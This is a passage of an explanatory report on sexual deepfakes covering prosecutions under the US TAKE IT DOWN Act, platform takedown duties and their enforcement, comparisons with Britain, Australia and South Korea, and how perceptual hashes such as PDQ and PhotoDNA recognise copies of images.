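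The other two defendants are Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (May 2026), Shannon published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them private individuals. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

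The low count of three defendants excludes deepfake cases prosecuted by American states and those brought under older laws on child sexual abuse material, which carry far longer sentences. One Ohio man received 14 years for distributing real abuse material and using AI to alter images of children he had access to, according to the US Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. The three cases suggest that federal prosecutors have so far used the Act against persistent harassers and people with large audiences. Beck doubts that the Act will do much about isolated cases.

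### Seized websites

In June 2026 American authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first such seizure under the Act. Italian police had brought the site to the US Department of Justice's attention, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police seized cryptocurrency and arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of being an administrator. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, or about 22 items per person. They also counted 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month.

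The seizure is some evidence that labeling a picture as fake does not take it outside the Act. CFAKE's landing page described its content as digitally altered photos of well-known people, and a federal judge still found probable cause that the site was breaking the law. The evidence is weak because a judge considering a warrant normally hears only the government's side, and probable cause is a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

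The Manhattan district attorney made New York's seizure that September under a 2023 state law. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reports that the district attorney took over 12 sites showing about 1,200 people. His office believed it was the largest seizure of such sites in history. That may be right by number of sites, but the French figures for CFAKE give nearly twelve times as many victims. The district attorney said he could act against any site accessible from Manhattan, which would include most of the web.

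In a domain seizure, the authorities take a website's address away from its owner, and this works the same way whether the pictures are real or generated. American and French authorities used the method in October 2026 against NudeLeaksTeens, which sold stolen photographs, according to the US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). Users keep whatever they have downloaded, and an operator who is still free can register another name. The method also works only against sites devoted to abuse, so the authorities will not use it on the large social platform where Joanne's picture appeared.

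### Figures from South Korea, Britain and Australia

South Korea has the fullest police statistics. Its National Police Agency recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. In 2024 it caught 682 suspects, of whom 548 (80%) were teenagers, including 104 under 14. In the year to October 2025, which overlaps slightly with the 2024 count, it recorded 1,553 cases, and teenagers fell to about 62% of suspects.

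In August 2024 the press exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms in which users swapped deepfakes of classmates and colleagues. Victims began to search for their own pictures, police began a crackdown, and two months later the law became broader. The almost sevenfold jump that year therefore doesn't mean that the abuse grew by as much. The figures also count suspects, not convictions. One suspect may account for many cases, or several suspects for one case, so dividing 682 by 1,202 doesn't give a detection rate. The figures do suggest that police who take these cases seriously can identify many offenders, even when the offenders use an app known for privacy.

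British charging data is older and less useful. When the charity Refuge asked police forces for their records, 24 reported a total of 13,860 intimate image offences between January 2019 and July 2022. Only 4% had led to a charge or summons, though some of the remaining cases may still have been open. The figures include few deepfakes, because the offence then in force excluded them, and they don't cover the creation offence, which came later. The low rate is still a warning, because in most of those cases the victim could probably have named the person who leaked her photograph, whereas Joanne can't name the person responsible.

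Australia can also punish people without a criminal trial, through civil cases that need a lower standard of proof. Its Online Safety Act 2021 allows the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, to ask a court for a civil penalty against anyone who posts an intimate image without consent, including a generated one. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes. He had earlier told the regulator that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia, and police arrested him after he travelled there. The case shows that the power works against an offender who can be found and comes within reach of an Australian court, but not how often the regulator finds offenders or whether they pay.

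### Suing the maker

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to sue, as Dynamis LLP's *Navigating the TAKE IT DOWN Act in Litigation* notes, although a criminal court must order a convicted publisher to pay restitution. A victim suing in federal court must rely on the 2022 right to sue. If a court accepts that this covers deepfakes, she can claim $150,000 without proving how much she lost. S. 1837, the bill that would add digital forgeries, would keep that amount but allow $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with assault, stalking or harassment.

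Victims have sued under existing law. In early 2024, a New Jersey high-school student sued a classmate in federal court over nude images she said he had made with a nudification tool. According to Beck, Elon Musk's company X has also sued a user for misusing Grok, after police had arrested the user, but that suit protects the company and victims receive no money from it. No national count of such claims exists, and settlements may never become public.

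Large awards can also be misleading. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former partner who had posted real intimate images of her, a sum no ordinary defendant could pay. Joanne would first have to pay a lawyer to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to disclose who opened the account, before she knew whether the defendant had any money.

### Whether the law deters

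After the CFAKE seizure, the US attorney in New Jersey warned that abusers "should not mistake online anonymity for immunity". Few offenders will ever appear in court, so much of the case for these laws depends on such warnings deterring people from making the pictures. To be deterred, Joanne's acquaintance would have to know that the law forbids making the picture, believe that police could trace him, and think this likely enough to change his decision.

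There is little evidence on whether offenders know the law. In the British police survey of 1,700 people, about a quarter either saw nothing wrong with making and sharing a sexual deepfake without consent or felt neutral about it. South Korea's education ministry surveyed 2,145 secondary-school pupils in late 2024, and 54.8% gave "as a joke" as a reason people make such pictures. Neither survey shows how many people know the law, because both measured attitudes, and someone can think an act is harmless while knowing it is illegal.

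The known cases are encouraging about whether police can identify offenders, but they are unrepresentative because they include only offenders who were caught. Ohio police questioned Strahler, whom the victim knew, two days after she came to them. According to Beck, investigators linked Shannon to his account by comparing its profile picture with his driving-licence records, but a more careful offender wouldn't use a picture of himself. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) quotes experts who say that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. The eighteen pictures on the phone present a more basic problem, because nobody knows there is anything to investigate.

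Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence, though most research on this covers crimes other than deepfake abuse. If the finding holds for deepfakes, South Korea's police crackdown should matter more than the accompanying increase in the maximum sentence from five years to seven. Strahler's case suggests that punishment already under way can also fail to deter. Local police had arrested him and a court had ordered him to stay away from one victim, but three months later her co-workers began to receive the pictures.

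The nearest thing to a direct test of deterrence is a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. In it, 1.8% admitted to some involvement in making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. They included people in countries with specific laws, and the researchers concluded that such laws are inadequate to deter. That goes further than the data allows, because the survey can't show how many deepfakes there would have been without the laws. No published study has compared the number of sexual deepfakes people made before and after their country criminalized making them, so whether criminal law deters makers remains untested.

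There is better evidence that the law can influence people who run deepfake websites than people who use them. In April 2024, days after the British government announced that it would make creating sexual deepfakes a crime, two large deepfake sites blocked visitors from the UK, even though Parliament had not yet passed the law. Operators have a business to lose and may take legal advice, which makes them easier to deter than individual users.

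Criminal penalties are also less likely to deter children than adults, and many suspects are children. The threat of seven years in prison means little to a 13-year-old in South Korea, where criminal responsibility begins at 14 and younger offenders go to a family court. In England and Wales it begins at 10, but youth courts seldom detain first offenders. In the US, two teenage boys received probation over fake images in March 2026, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). Critics conclude that new offences will give some children a criminal record without preventing much abuse.

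The objection is strong against long maximum sentences but weaker against having an offence at all. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate usually shows it to other pupils, and they know who he is. If the certainty of being caught deters offenders, a school where pupils report these pictures and staff act on the reports may do more than a higher maximum sentence. That depends on adults taking the pictures seriously, which is easier when they are illegal.

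## What takedown laws require and whether platforms comply

Victims can try to get deepfakes removed even if the police never find out who made them, because they only need to know where the images are. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Before then, US federal law gave platforms little reason to remove such an image of an adult unless somebody claimed copyright in it.

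### How a request works

The person in the picture can file the request herself or authorise someone else, such as a lawyer, to do it. She doesn't need an account on the platform, according to a guide for businesses from the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the Act. The U.S. Congress set four conditions for a valid request, which must be in writing:

- It carries a physical or electronic signature.
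- It identifies the picture and gives the platform enough information to find it.
- It includes a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide.
- It gives contact details.

Joanne could request removal by pasting in the link to the first post, writing that she never agreed to the picture or its publication, typing her name and adding an email address. She would not have to prove her identity or that the picture is a deepfake.

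The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, so a request without a signature may not start the clock. The Act doesn't require the platform to point out the mistake. In its guide, the FTC partly addresses this by asking platforms to number every request and tell the person who made it whether they have removed the picture and, if not, why.

It is less clear how far a platform may investigate before it acts. The Act requires a statement of good faith but no evidence, which suggests the platform should normally accept that statement. The platform could presumably still reject a request about a picture that shows no nudity or sexual act.

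The FTC interprets the Take It Down Act's removal section as covering digital forgeries as well as real images, but a court could disagree.

Unlike the criminal offence, the duty to remove has no conditions about harm or public concern, so a platform may have to take down a picture even if publishing it was not a crime.

### Copies and new pictures

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Act doesn't define these terms, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. "Known" is also puzzling, because a platform doesn't yet know about a copy it still has to find. The FTC reads the duty broadly, as requiring the platform to find duplicates even if the victim hasn't reported them.

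The word "identical" is a bigger problem for victims. Resaving a picture often changes the file without visibly changing the image, so a rule limited to identical files would miss many reposts. Orrick, a law firm, suggests that platforms consider perceptual hashing, which can recognise altered copies, but its advice is about reducing risk and may go further than the Act requires. A platform could argue that the stranger's cropped repost isn't identical to the first post. Joanne has found the repost, so she can avoid that argument by reporting it too.

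A variant is not an identical copy under any reading of the Act, so each one needs its own request. If the man posted a new variant every two days and the platform took the full 48 hours to remove each one, there would always be a fake nude of Joanne online, even though the platform had complied with the Act. The Act doesn't require the platform to suspend his account. US copyright law is stricter on this point, because a platform that wants protection from lawsuits must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

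The Act also doesn't explicitly require platforms to stop a removed picture from coming back. The FTC only asks them to consider hashing for that purpose. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day the takedown duty took effect, concedes that victims may struggle to report pictures as fast as a generator can make them. But it suggests that there may be no alternative to making victims report each one, since a platform can't otherwise be sure that a nude isn't consensual pornography.

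### Which services the Act covers

The duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly host what users post, such as social networks, and to sites that publish NCII as a regular part of their business, such as dedicated deepfake sites. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mainly publish material they select themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. If the man emailed a picture to Joanne's colleagues, she could not use the Act to make the email provider delete it.

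The FTC counts messaging services as covered platforms, and its guide mentions images in messages. A platform's lawyer might argue that the duty applies only to a picture "published" on the service, which raises the same question about private groups as the criminal offence does. Joanne's more basic problem is that she doesn't know the group exists, so she can't tell the platform where to look. If a member told her, she could file a request, but on an encrypted service the company can't search other people's messages for copies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims never see.

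A platform that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, but under the FTC's general powers each day of a continuing failure counts separately, so one picture left up for 30 days could cost a platform about $1.6 million. The FTC would have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that misses an occasional copy probably won't be penalised. Victims can't sue a platform under the Act, but they can complain to the FTC.

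### Britain and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, but it originally set no specific deadline. In February 2026 the British government announced a 48-hour limit for intimate images, to be added through what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The maximum fine under the Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a large platform, that is far more than the American penalty for a single picture.

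Ofcom, the regulator, has to consult before it changes its codes of practice on how platforms should comply, so Britain is some way behind the US in introducing its limit. Ministers also said a victim should have to report an image only once, which would help Joanne with copies of her pictures on other platforms but not with new variants.

In Australia, a victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, who can send a removal notice to the platform, the company hosting the site or the person who posted the picture. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply. An official reviews the case before anyone has to remove anything, which should reduce mistakes but makes the scheme depend on how many complaints the regulator's staff can handle. Notices can still fail against individuals abroad, as when Anthony Rotondo dismissed the one he received.

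### Why copyright seldom helps

For years the most effective way to get a leaked photograph removed was to claim copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American platform avoids liability for users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) compares the TAKE IT DOWN Act's procedure to the DMCA's, but the DMCA, unlike that Act, does not set a deadline in hours.

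Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman whose former partner leaks her selfies has a good claim. If a friend took Joanne's wedding photo, the friend would have to complain on her behalf or transfer the copyright to her. If Joanne took it herself, she could argue that the nudified version copies her photo, because her face, pose and the background are still there. The argument is much weaker if the maker used only her face, or trained a model on several photographs, because the result may not reproduce any single photograph.

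A copyright complaint can also put the victim at risk. X, formerly Twitter, sends the complainant's full name, email address and street address to the user who posted the picture, who may also be the person who made the fake.

| Route | Who starts it | Time limit | What the person who posted can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown, or someone she authorises | 48 hours from a valid request | The Act provides no appeal |
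| US copyright complaint | The copyright owner or an agent | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | File a counter-notice, or sue over a knowingly false claim |
| Australian removal notice | The regulator, usually after a complaint | Normally 24 hours | Ask a tribunal to review the notice |
| UK Online Safety Act | Anyone who reports the image | Swiftly; the government's new limit is 48 hours | Complain to the platform |

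### An experiment on X

The most direct evidence on how a platform handles reports of sexual deepfakes comes from before the removal duty applied. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity.

The pictures showed five invented women, all white and apparently in their mid-20s to mid-30s, nude from the waist up. The researchers used face-recognition software and reverse-image searches to check that none of them resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, with hashtags common on pornographic posts. The researchers then waited at least ten days to give X time to find the pictures on its own.

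To report the pictures, the researchers opened five more accounts in the names of the invented women and sent a separate form for each picture. The copyright reports claimed copyright in the photo, and the others said that it showed the person reporting it. Both types said that she did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately. The copyright reports also included extra legal wording, because X had responded to a shorter version in a trial run by asking for more information.

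X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright violations within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity during the three-week study. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright violations but took no action against the other five, although its policy prohibited sexual deepfakes and called for immediately suspending anyone who posted them.

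Chance can't plausibly explain such a lopsided result, even if the 25 removals reflect only about five decisions by X, which removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another. Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to the law, since a federal statute backed the copyright reports and only X's own policy backed the others. That is plausible, but the two forms also differed in other ways. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, so a real victim might have had more success with it.

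The posts also received only about eight views each on average, and moderators may deal first with pictures that many people have seen. The hashtags could have made the posts look like consensual pornography, which X allows. The study tested only X and used only pictures of young white women, so it can't show how other companies behaved or how X treated other victims.

In another trial, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one copy for copyright violation. X left the duplicate up, even when the same account had posted both. Under the old system, a victim therefore had to find every copy herself. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's rule on identical copies should change that.

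### What has changed since May 2026

Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store, where users could report an app under a general "pornography" option. X, which had ignored the researchers' nudity reports in 2024, now had an option that named the Act.

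Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky placed the option under "Adult content" and didn't appear to let people without an account use it. Snap's in-app menu had no option for deepfakes. TikTok and YouTube had suitable forms online but, as far as Indicator could tell, not in the ordinary menu for reporting a post. A Cornell Tech student found that advertisements for paid removal services can push a platform's form down the search results, so some victims may never reach it. Months earlier, Branum (2025), of the digital-rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, had warned in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that if reporting requires an account, victims might have to give sensitive personal information to sites that check ages just to report a picture.

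Indicator tested platforms' forms for requesting removal, but not whether the platforms then removed anything. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the X experiment since the Act took effect, so it is still unknown whether platforms meet the 48-hour limit. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months, but offered no figures. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) complain that they can't see how platforms decide which posts to remove, and expect it will take lawsuits to find out.

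The FTC began in May 2026 with letters from its chairman reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. On 19 May it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudification tools, according to an FTC press release.

The legal theory in those 12 letters is a little strained. In its template, the FTC accuses the recipient of failing to give people a way to request the removal of images on its site, though it says this isn't a formal finding. The accusation makes sense for a tool with a public gallery, but the tool in Joanne's case returned its pictures to the man who uploaded her photo. She also doesn't know which tool he used, so a removal form on its website wouldn't help her.

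Since then the FTC's public activity under the Act has been mostly advice. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains how to complain, and it scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act*. By early December it did not appear to have announced a case against any platform for breaking the removal rule. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, cites domain seizures as evidence of enforcement, but seizing a site that specialises in deepfakes doesn't show whether ordinary platforms answer removal requests on time.

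Six months is a short time to investigate and bring a case, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the FTC doesn't intend to enforce the rule. But without a case, no court has decided what "reasonable efforts" or "known identical copies" means, and platforms don't yet know what penalties they will face for missing a deadline.

### Will platforms remove too much?

Critics of the Act worry more that platforms will hastily remove lawful pictures than that they will act too slowly. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an illegal picture but not for removing a lawful one. The Act also protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals if the circumstances made the publication look unlawful, even if it turns out to have been lawful. Techdirt points out that the Act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests and doesn't require platforms to let users appeal. A moderator who has 48 hours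 to decide and can't tell whether a nude is consensual therefore has a strong incentive to delete it.

Someone who dislikes a performer could pose as her and ask a platform to remove her work. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the likely victims of such false requests include trans people and sex workers who post pictures of themselves by choice. Jess Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" on Eric Goldman's blog.

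Supporters answer that a narrower law would fail victims. In the memo *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bond (2025), a former Justice Department official, argues that the removal process is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as strict scrutiny requires. There is also a good practical argument for a short deadline. Qiwei and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour limit may act after most viewers have seen the picture. A full hearing before removal would protect lawful posts better, but would be almost useless to Joanne.

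The immunity clause probably matters less than its critics suggest. American platforms could already remove nearly anything with little legal risk, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects them from most lawsuits over users' posts. The Act made it legally riskier to leave a picture up. Congress could therefore keep the deadline and still add an appeal for users and a penalty for knowingly false requests, both of which copyright law has had since 1998.

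Even with those safeguards, people misuse copyright complaints. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors continue to exploit the system and increasingly use AI. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied copyright complaints, mostly automated requests to Google's search engine, and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. The rate may differ for intimate images, because companies sent most of the copyright complaints in bulk, whereas a victim usually writes about pictures of herself.

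The experiment on X supports arguments both for and against a legal duty to remove images. X ignored every report made only under its own policy, which is a strong argument for such a duty. But it removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group even though the researchers probably had no valid claim to them, because US law doesn't protect generated images without enough human authorship. A platform under legal pressure seems willing to remove a picture without looking closely at the claim.

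Another concern is that politicians could use the Act to suppress criticism. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Most criticism of a president contains no nudity, so platforms can quickly reject requests to remove it. Realistic sexual satire is more vulnerable to removal, since the removal section has no exception for matters of public concern. Platforms could also remove more than the Act covers for fear of offending the government, but no such case has become widely known.

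Pfefferkorn also predicted that the FTC would go easy on companies close to the administration, particularly X. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia, rather than the FTC, sued X's owner SpaceX over sexual images made with Grok and their spread on X (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). This doesn't show that the FTC is protecting X, because the main wave of Grok images came months before the removal duty took effect, and the FTC doesn't seem to have sued any of X's competitors under the Act either.

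Platforms hold data that could settle much of this dispute, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it. Techdirt asks them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removals take and how many pictures they later restore. It considers the end of 2026 a reasonable date to start. The number of restored pictures would be the most useful check on wrongful removal, but a platform that gives users no way to appeal will restore few pictures even if it wrongly removes many.

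## How perceptual hashing recognises a picture, and where it errs

To remove every copy of Joanne's picture, a platform has to recognise it among millions of uploads, even when people have resized or cropped it. Perceptual hashing can do this for a deepfake as well as for a photograph, but its reliability depends on how people have altered the picture.

### Exact and approximate hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short string of digits, and the same file always produces the same string. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, as Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains. If two files have the same cryptographic hash, they are almost certainly identical. Investigators have long used these hashes to find exact copies of child abuse images, but the hashes no longer match once an app has recompressed the picture.

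A perceptual hash, by contrast, changes only a little when the picture does. In a simple example from Ofcom, software turns a picture grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is lighter or darker than the average. The 25 digits roughly describe where the light and dark areas are. If someone resaves the picture at lower quality, most squares stay on the same side of the average, so most digits stay the same.

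### How PDQ works

Facebook, now Meta, published its algorithm PDQ in August 2019 for anyone to use. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes it as inspired by an older algorithm called pHash. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, compare PDQ with 20 other ways of recognising images. It works in four steps:

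1. The software shrinks the picture, turns it to greyscale and smooths it into a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some are broad, such as a picture that is light at the top and dark at the bottom, and others are fine, such as the texture of hair.
3. The software keeps the 256 broadest patterns, arranged 16 by 16, with a number for the strength of each.
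4. It finds the median of these 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit hash. Resizing and compression barely change it because they mostly affect fine detail, which PDQ has already thrown away. Slightly brightening the whole picture also has little effect, because it hardly changes which patterns are above the median.

PDQ also produces a quality score, which is low for a picture with few features, such as a blank wall. The official advice, quoted in software documentation on pkg.go.dev, is to discard any hash with a score of 49 or less.

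Companies can exchange hashes without exchanging the pictures, although researchers have partly reconstructed pictures from some kinds of hash.

### Distance and threshold

The Hamming distance between two PDQ hashes is the number of bits that differ between them, from 0 to 256. Two pictures match if this distance is at or below a chosen threshold, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev gives 31 as the recommended threshold.

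This example shortens the hash to 16 bits and sets the threshold at 2, which is about the same proportion. The hashes in the table are invented. The variant shows Joanne in a new pose against a new background.

| Picture | Invented hash | Bits that differ from the first post | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 1011 0010 0110 1001 | 0 | Yes |
| Resized copy | 1011 0010 0101 1001 | 2 | Yes |
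| Heavily cropped copy | 0111 0100 0110 1010 | 6 | No |
| Variant | 0111 1000 1010 0101 | 8 | No |

The variant differs in half of its bits, as one would expect from an unrelated picture. Each bit in the hashes of two unrelated pictures has about an even chance of matching, so full PDQ hashes should differ in about 128 bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, checked this on 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photographs and found an average distance of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8.

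If the bits were independent coin tosses, the chance that two unrelated pictures would differ in 31 places or fewer would be about 1 in 10^37. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to set the threshold for its own hash. For PDQ on real pictures, the calculation gives far too low a chance. The closest pair that McKeown and Buchanan found differed in only 10 bits. They had removed only exact duplicate files, so that pair may have been two versions of one photograph, but a realistic error rate still has to come from tests on real pictures.

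### Which copies PDQ finds

McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the photographs and compared each result with its original. The table gives their averages for PDQ, converted to bits.

| Change to the picture | Average bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Saved at low JPEG quality | 2 |
| Enlarged by half | 6 |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in a corner | 26 |
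| 5% trimmed from each edge | 83 |
| Unrelated photograph, for comparison | 128 |

With a threshold of 31, PDQ would recognise nearly all the compressed and enlarged copies, most of the watermarked ones and hardly any of the cropped ones.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) got similar results in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, using 225,887 child abuse images from ten Australian police investigations. After they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% still matched. When they put a large, opaque police logo in the corner, PDQ missed just over half. Cropping less than 5% of a picture was enough to push the distance between the hashes past their matching threshold of 30, and at about 20% the hashes looked almost unrelated.

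Cropping changes the hash so much because each wave pattern covers the whole frame. When someone trims an edge and the software scales the rest to fill the grid, everything in the picture moves. Singhi and colleagues give a similar explanation for hashes that divide a picture into squares, which a crop shifts out of alignment.

Dalins and colleagues suggest treating cropping as an attempt to avoid detection. That may be reasonable for people who trade child abuse images, but people routinely crop ordinary social media posts. The stranger who reposted Joanne's picture may only have wanted to cut off a caption. Unless he trimmed very little, PDQ would probably miss his repost at the recommended threshold, even though anyone could see it was the same picture. A platform that runs PDQ on every upload and finds no copies could therefore still be hosting one.

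One remedy is to store extra hashes for altered versions of each picture and accept looser matches. When Dalins and colleagues tried the extra hashes on cropped pictures, the closest one still differed by about 57 bits on average. To match these pictures, the threshold would have to rise to nearly 60 bits, which they warn would produce more false positives.

Another remedy is a neural network trained to give similar codes to different versions of a picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped product photographs to the central 70% of their width and height, about half the area, and searched for the originals among 98,985 images. PDQ never ranked the original first. DINOv2-S, a general-purpose network, did so 91% of the time, and SSCD, a network built to detect copies, did so 98% of the time.

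PDQ detected 49.5% of the altered pictures across 35 kinds of alteration, and the best network detected 75.5%, with thresholds that allowed about one false match in ten million comparisons. These averages depend heavily on which alterations the researchers chose. Some of the alterations were difficult, such as pasting a picture onto another at half size, so PDQ probably finds more than half of the copies that people ordinarily share.

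Facebook released a related algorithm for video alongside PDQ. In tests on 3,366 videos, Dalins and colleagues found that the video algorithm reliably recognised resized and compressed copies but often missed cropped ones.

### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known child abuse images. According to Ofcom, it divides a picture into squares and measures the strength of the edges, where light turns to dark, in each one. The resulting hash has 1,152 bits, which software reads as 144 numbers between 0 and 255.

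The distance between two PhotoDNA hashes is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. PhotoDNA thresholds are therefore on a different scale from PDQ's, and a PhotoDNA threshold of 150 isn't necessarily looser than a PDQ threshold of 31.

More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, according to a 2023 European Commission report, but outsiders know much less about it than about PDQ. Microsoft licenses it mainly for child protection and has not published the exact algorithm or its thresholds. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their comparison because they could not readily obtain it, and other researchers have had to rely on leaked code.

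### Copies match but variants usually don't

PDQ and PhotoDNA compare the layout of two pictures and don't identify the people in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar pictures of different hamburgers might. So the hash of one variant of a fake seldom helps to find another, and a fake nude of Joanne might match a picture of another woman in nearly the same pose and room.

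The calculation is also the same whether a picture came from a camera or a generator. A copied deepfake should therefore match as reliably as a copied photograph, and if the platform has the hash of the man's first post, it can find resized and recompressed reposts. Singhi and colleagues tested their hash on AI-generated images by comparing originals with altered copies, not with new images of the same subject.

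Variants made from a single photograph are a harder case. The man uploaded one wedding photo, and the tool may have kept Joanne's face, her pose and the background in all twenty pictures and changed only the body. Their hashes would then be more alike than those of unrelated pictures, and some might fall within the threshold, depending on how much of the frame the tool repainted. No published study appears to have tested this on sexual deepfakes, or on any set of generated pictures of the same person.

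The closest evidence concerns products in an online shop. Kazempourradi and colleagues started with 1,000 photographs of products that already had another photograph in their database. They set aside 54 that turned out to be edited versions of the photograph in the database, for example with a different colour. PDQ matched almost none of the rest. In 216 trials with the edited versions, PDQ matched 31 (14%) and SSCD matched 139 (64%).

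If pictures of people behave like pictures of products, a variant in a new scene will almost never match, while one that keeps the wedding scene sometimes will. Those matches would help Joanne somewhat. But a nudified picture that keeps the layout of the wedding photo may have a hash close to that of the photo itself, so a platform that loosened its threshold to catch more variants could flag the innocent original on her own profile.

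### A test on 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the most detailed independent test of PhotoDNA in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026). They also tested NeuralHash, a 96-bit hash that Apple designed in 2021 to find child abuse images in people's iCloud photos. Apple withdrew that plan after criticism over privacy.

The researchers hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared each one with all the others, about 20.5 billion pairs in total. They identified at least 4,629 images that duplicated others or looked similar enough that they should match. They counted matches between pictures that looked different as false positives, and missed matches between pictures that looked alike as false negatives.

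| Algorithm and rule for a match | False matches | Share of similar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | 64.7% |

The NeuralHash result greatly understates how well Apple's system would have recognised copies, because it counts only identical hashes. Apple's documents indicate that the system would also have accepted near matches. McKeown and Buchanan found that heavily compressed copies had the same NeuralHash as their originals only 49% of the time, although on average fewer than one of the 96 bits differed. Accepting near matches would therefore have caught many more copies. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reply that it would also have increased the number of false positives, which they already consider too high.

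PhotoDNA's 24.1% miss rate may overstate how often it would miss reposts of a known picture. The study's examples of similar pictures include identical images, images with a different colour filter and separate photographs of a person in very close poses. A photograph taken a second later is not a copy of the first, so a tool for finding copies hasn't necessarily failed if it doesn't match the two. The study doesn't give separate miss rates for copies and close poses, and the rate for resaved copies could be much lower.

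Photographs in similar poses are in some ways more like variants than copies. If they made up most of the misses, PhotoDNA would be better at recognising copies than the headline figure suggests, and worse at matching two similar pictures of the same woman.

### The makers' claims

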